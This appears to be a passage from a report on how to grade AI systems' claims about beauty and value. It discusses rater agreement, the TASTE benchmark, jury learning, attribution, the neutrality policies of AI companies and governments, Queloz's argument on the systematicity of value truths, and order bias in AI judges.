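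This method requires at least 60% agreement among the experts, but whether a set of votes meets that threshold can depend on how agreement is calculated. In our ten-rater case, 70% of the raters gave the more popular verdict, which would pass. If agreement is instead measured as the share of rater pairs who gave the same verdict, only 24 of the 45 pairs agree, or 53%, which would fail.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used expert taste as a standard to test whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. They say that for tasks this hard to verify, they have to treat human judgement as the ground truth. An AI model wrote the proposals, and four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

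The researchers' estimated agreement was 53% before the discussions and 68% for preferences they held with strong confidence afterwards. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%. The 77% therefore applies to the clearest cases, not to research proposals in general.

Some of the early disagreement came from misreading a proposal, which discussion can fix, and some was about how well a technique would work. Both kinds seem to involve ordinary mistakes that evidence could expose. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

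The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' favourite 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. A model can evidently do excellent checkable work without sharing this group's taste. The models' taste isn't necessarily worse, because the researchers might be wrong about which proposals are better.

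Expert judgments about a research proposal could eventually be checked against the outcome, which can prove a panel wrong. *DesignTaste* describes a related test, the Tasteful Agent, which asks models to choose a course of action at decision points from research and engineering tasks without knowing how things turned out. Judgments about a poem can't be checked against a later event in this way, unless one counts the test of time, which consists of more people's opinions.

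People who hold either of two positions on beauty can therefore use the same expert labels. A follower of Hume can say that the poem's beauty consists in the response of qualified critics, so the teachers' joint verdict settles whether it is beautiful. A realist can treat the teachers as witnesses who are probably reliable but could all be wrong.

### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can record all the raters' answers instead of choosing between the seven and the three. *Jury Learning* (2022), by Gordon, Lam and colleagues, is an early example, applied to problems such as deciding which online comments are toxic. Its model predicts how each rater would label a comment. The developer specifies what kinds of people should sit on a jury, and the system gives the verdict that such a jury would reach. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed.

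A jury of all ten raters labels our poem "beautiful", while a jury of poetry teachers labels it "not beautiful". The method doesn't show which jury is right, but unlike a single label, it shows whose ratings the developer chose to use.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition for models that learn from disagreement. In one task, models predicted the spread of labels for each item, which for the poem would be 70% "beautiful" and 30% "not beautiful". In the other, they predicted the label that each named rater gave.

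A model can predict the spread of opinion perfectly and still be wrong about most individuals. Suppose it correctly predicts seven votes for the poem and three against, but names the wrong three people as the dissenters. It has mislabelled the three real dissenters and three people who liked the poem, so it is right about only four people out of ten. To recommend poems to Ann, a model needs to predict her own vote, not just the spread.

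A developer may be able to estimate the spread of judgments in a group by first predicting each person's judgments. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, had language models predict each rater's own labels from examples, then pooled the predictions. This gave competitive estimates of the spread.

People can easily misread a spread of ratings as a probability. "70% of raters call it beautiful" doesn't mean there is a 70% chance that it is beautiful. For comparison, if seven out of ten people said that *The Starry Night* was on canvas, the other three would be wrong, and a museum's record would be much better evidence than the vote.

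A relativist can read the rater-by-rater record as a list of standards by which "It is beautiful" is true or false, and a contextualist can read it as a list of what would be true when said by each rater. An expressivist can read it as a survey of attitudes. A realist can also accept the record of who said what and add that some raters were mistaken. The record rules out only ignoring the minority's votes.

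### Saying whose opinion it is

An AI system can also avoid the problem by reporting other people's judgments instead of making its own. "Most critics admire it" is a statement about critics, so a grader can check it by reading reviews. In the example from the section on factual grading, PerplexityAI lost marks for stating a *Guardian* writer's prediction as its own, and would have passed if it had named the writer.

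Here is what the four methods record about the poem:

| Method | What it records | Grade for "It is beautiful" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Beautiful" | Correct |
| Panel of the three teachers | "Not beautiful" | Incorrect |
| Keeping disagreement | 70% yes and 30% no, or each rater's verdict | Correct by seven people's verdicts and incorrect by three |
| Attribution | "Seven of ten raters call it beautiful" | None, since the system makes a different statement |

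"Seven of ten raters call it beautiful" is true because it corresponds to a fact about what ten people said, and even an error theorist would accept it. To conclude from this count that "It is beautiful" is also true, a grader needs a further premise, such as that a thing is beautiful if most people who read it properly enjoy it. Counting votes can't test that premise, because people who reject it still agree about the count.

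When a developer reports that a model is "78% accurate" about which story is better, the developer has verified only that the model predicted 78% of some people's choices. That ability is useful, and it is all a publisher needs to find out what Reddit readers will like.

Attribution may not answer the question the user asked. Someone who wants to know whether a poem is beautiful may be told only what other people think of it, and may reasonably feel that the system has dodged the question. Attribution can also mislead while staying true. "Some critics find it sentimental" is true of almost any love poem, and a system could make any poem look bad by choosing which critics to mention. A grader who checks only whether each attribution is accurate would give such an answer full marks. Giving numbers helps, because "some admire it and some don't" is equally true of a seven-to-three vote and a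 99-to-one vote.

### What companies and governments ask for

AI companies' rules on value claims mostly cover politics and morality, but they show how developers want their models to handle questions without an agreed answer.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised it in October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A system that reports the vote on the poem and adds that it can't settle the matter clearly complies. It is less clear whether a flat "It is beautiful" does, because that depends on whether beauty is something a model could know about.

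OpenAI has been more explicit about why it stays out of moral disputes. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company explains that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It cites respect for people's autonomy and intellectual freedom as its reason. Someone could accept that reason and still think that there are moral facts, just as a teacher may keep quiet about which party to vote for while thinking that one is better.

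The February 2025 version, by contrast, had a rule called "Assume an objective point of view". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz lists it next to rules on presenting perspectives from across a spectrum of opinion and on not being sycophantic. OpenAI said at the time that models should answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully, without promoting an agenda. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, though he complains that many of the new examples are too easy to show what a model should do in hard cases.

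Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also asks Claude to be balanced on contested questions and not to volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. This applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and the constitution warns against false balance where the evidence is clear. Anthropic says it uses words like "good" in their ordinary sense, with whatever status the correct theory of ethics gives them. This deliberately leaves open whether realism, expressivism or some other view is right, so a grader can't use the document to choose between them.

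A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires United States agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must be truthful when users want factual information or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 on how to put these principles into contracts.

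The order works only if someone can separate factual statements from ideological ones. This is easy for a date but often hard for a word like "masterly" or "cruel", which both describes and evaluates. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, which is itself a disputed evaluation. An agency enforcing the order would therefore have to take sides on at least some value questions to decide what counts as neutral.

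All these rules treat disagreement as a sign that a system should hold back. That seems a reasonable policy for a product that people of every political persuasion use, but disagreement is a poor guide to what is true. Flat-earthers disagree with geographers, and a great many people once disagreed about whether slavery was wrong. Conversely, a system doesn't need to present both sides of whether *The Starry Night* is better than a beginner's copy. Anthropic's condition that the people who disagree must be informed excludes the flat-earthers. Applying it to moral questions, though, requires deciding who counts as informed, which is Hume's problem of choosing the critics.

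Jonathan Stray has proposed a definition of political neutrality that avoids choosing experts. Roughly, an answer to a controversial question is neutral if people on each side approve of it equally, and the best answer is the one with the highest equal approval. Suppose that three answers get these ratings:

| Answer | Approval on one side | Approval on the other |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% |
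| B | 60% | 60% |
| C | 30% | 30% |

Answers A and B have the same average, but A fails the definition because it pleases one side much more than the other. B ranks above C because both sides like it better. This approach is attractive because a researcher can use a survey to measure how much each side likes an answer, without deciding who is right.

But an answer can win approval without being true. If both sides share a false belief, an answer that repeats it may get 90% approval from each, and an accurate answer may get less. A grader should therefore check the factual claims separately, then use Stray's definition to judge how the system presents the dispute. For the poem, this definition would probably favour an answer that describes what the seven admire and what the three dislike. Both groups could approve of that answer while still disagreeing about whether the poem is beautiful.

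### Whether value statements can check one another

There is no reference answer for beauty, so a grader might try to check a system's evaluative statements against each other. This often works for factual statements. If a system writes that van Gogh was in the asylum at Saint-Rémy throughout June 1889 and also that he painted *The Starry Night* in Paris that month, a grader can tell without consulting a source that at least one of the statements is false.

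Matthieu Queloz argues in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025), published in *Philosophy & Technology*, that the hope that language models will come to represent the world accurately relies partly on truth being systematic, and that truths about value may not be. True statements about the world are consistent, and some support others. A model could use those links to fill gaps and correct mistakes in its training data. But many philosophers think truths about value are largely not like this, because genuine values conflict and no master principle ranks them. If so, a model can't work out the missing truths about value from the ones it has, and people can't hand their practical decisions over to it.

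An AI answer about whether a museum should lend a painting might say that there is a good reason to lend it, because more people would see it, and a good reason to keep it, because travel may damage the paint. Both statements can be true, and a grader who treated them as a contradiction and deleted one would make the answer worse. Together, they still don't settle whether the museum should lend the painting.

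Similarly, one poem may be beautiful because it is plain and another because it is lush. If a system learned from the first that plainness is a merit, and then marked down the second for lacking it, it would introduce a mistake by making its judgements coherent. This seems to be a strong point in Queloz's favour. It is also a reason to be cautious about rubrics, which apply the same weights to every poem.

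However, Queloz's argument doesn't make every check useless. It concerns how much we can infer from one truth about value to another, and we can still rule out contradictions where we can't make such inferences. "The museum ought to lend it more often, all things considered" contradicts "It is not the case that the museum ought to lend it more often, all things considered", and on most of the views in this report, nobody can correctly accept both at once by the same standard. Similarly, a system that ranks poem A above B, B above C, and C above A has made a mistake somewhere, unless it was comparing them in different respects.

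A grader can check an AI judge's verdicts for contradictions without having any theory of beauty. AI judges sometimes prefer whichever text they see first, so Chen and colleagues show each pair in both orders. If a judge prefers poem A in one order and poem B in the other, a grader can tell without an expert that at least one verdict is wrong or arbitrary. Passing this test proves much less than failing it, because a judge that always chose the longer poem would also pass.
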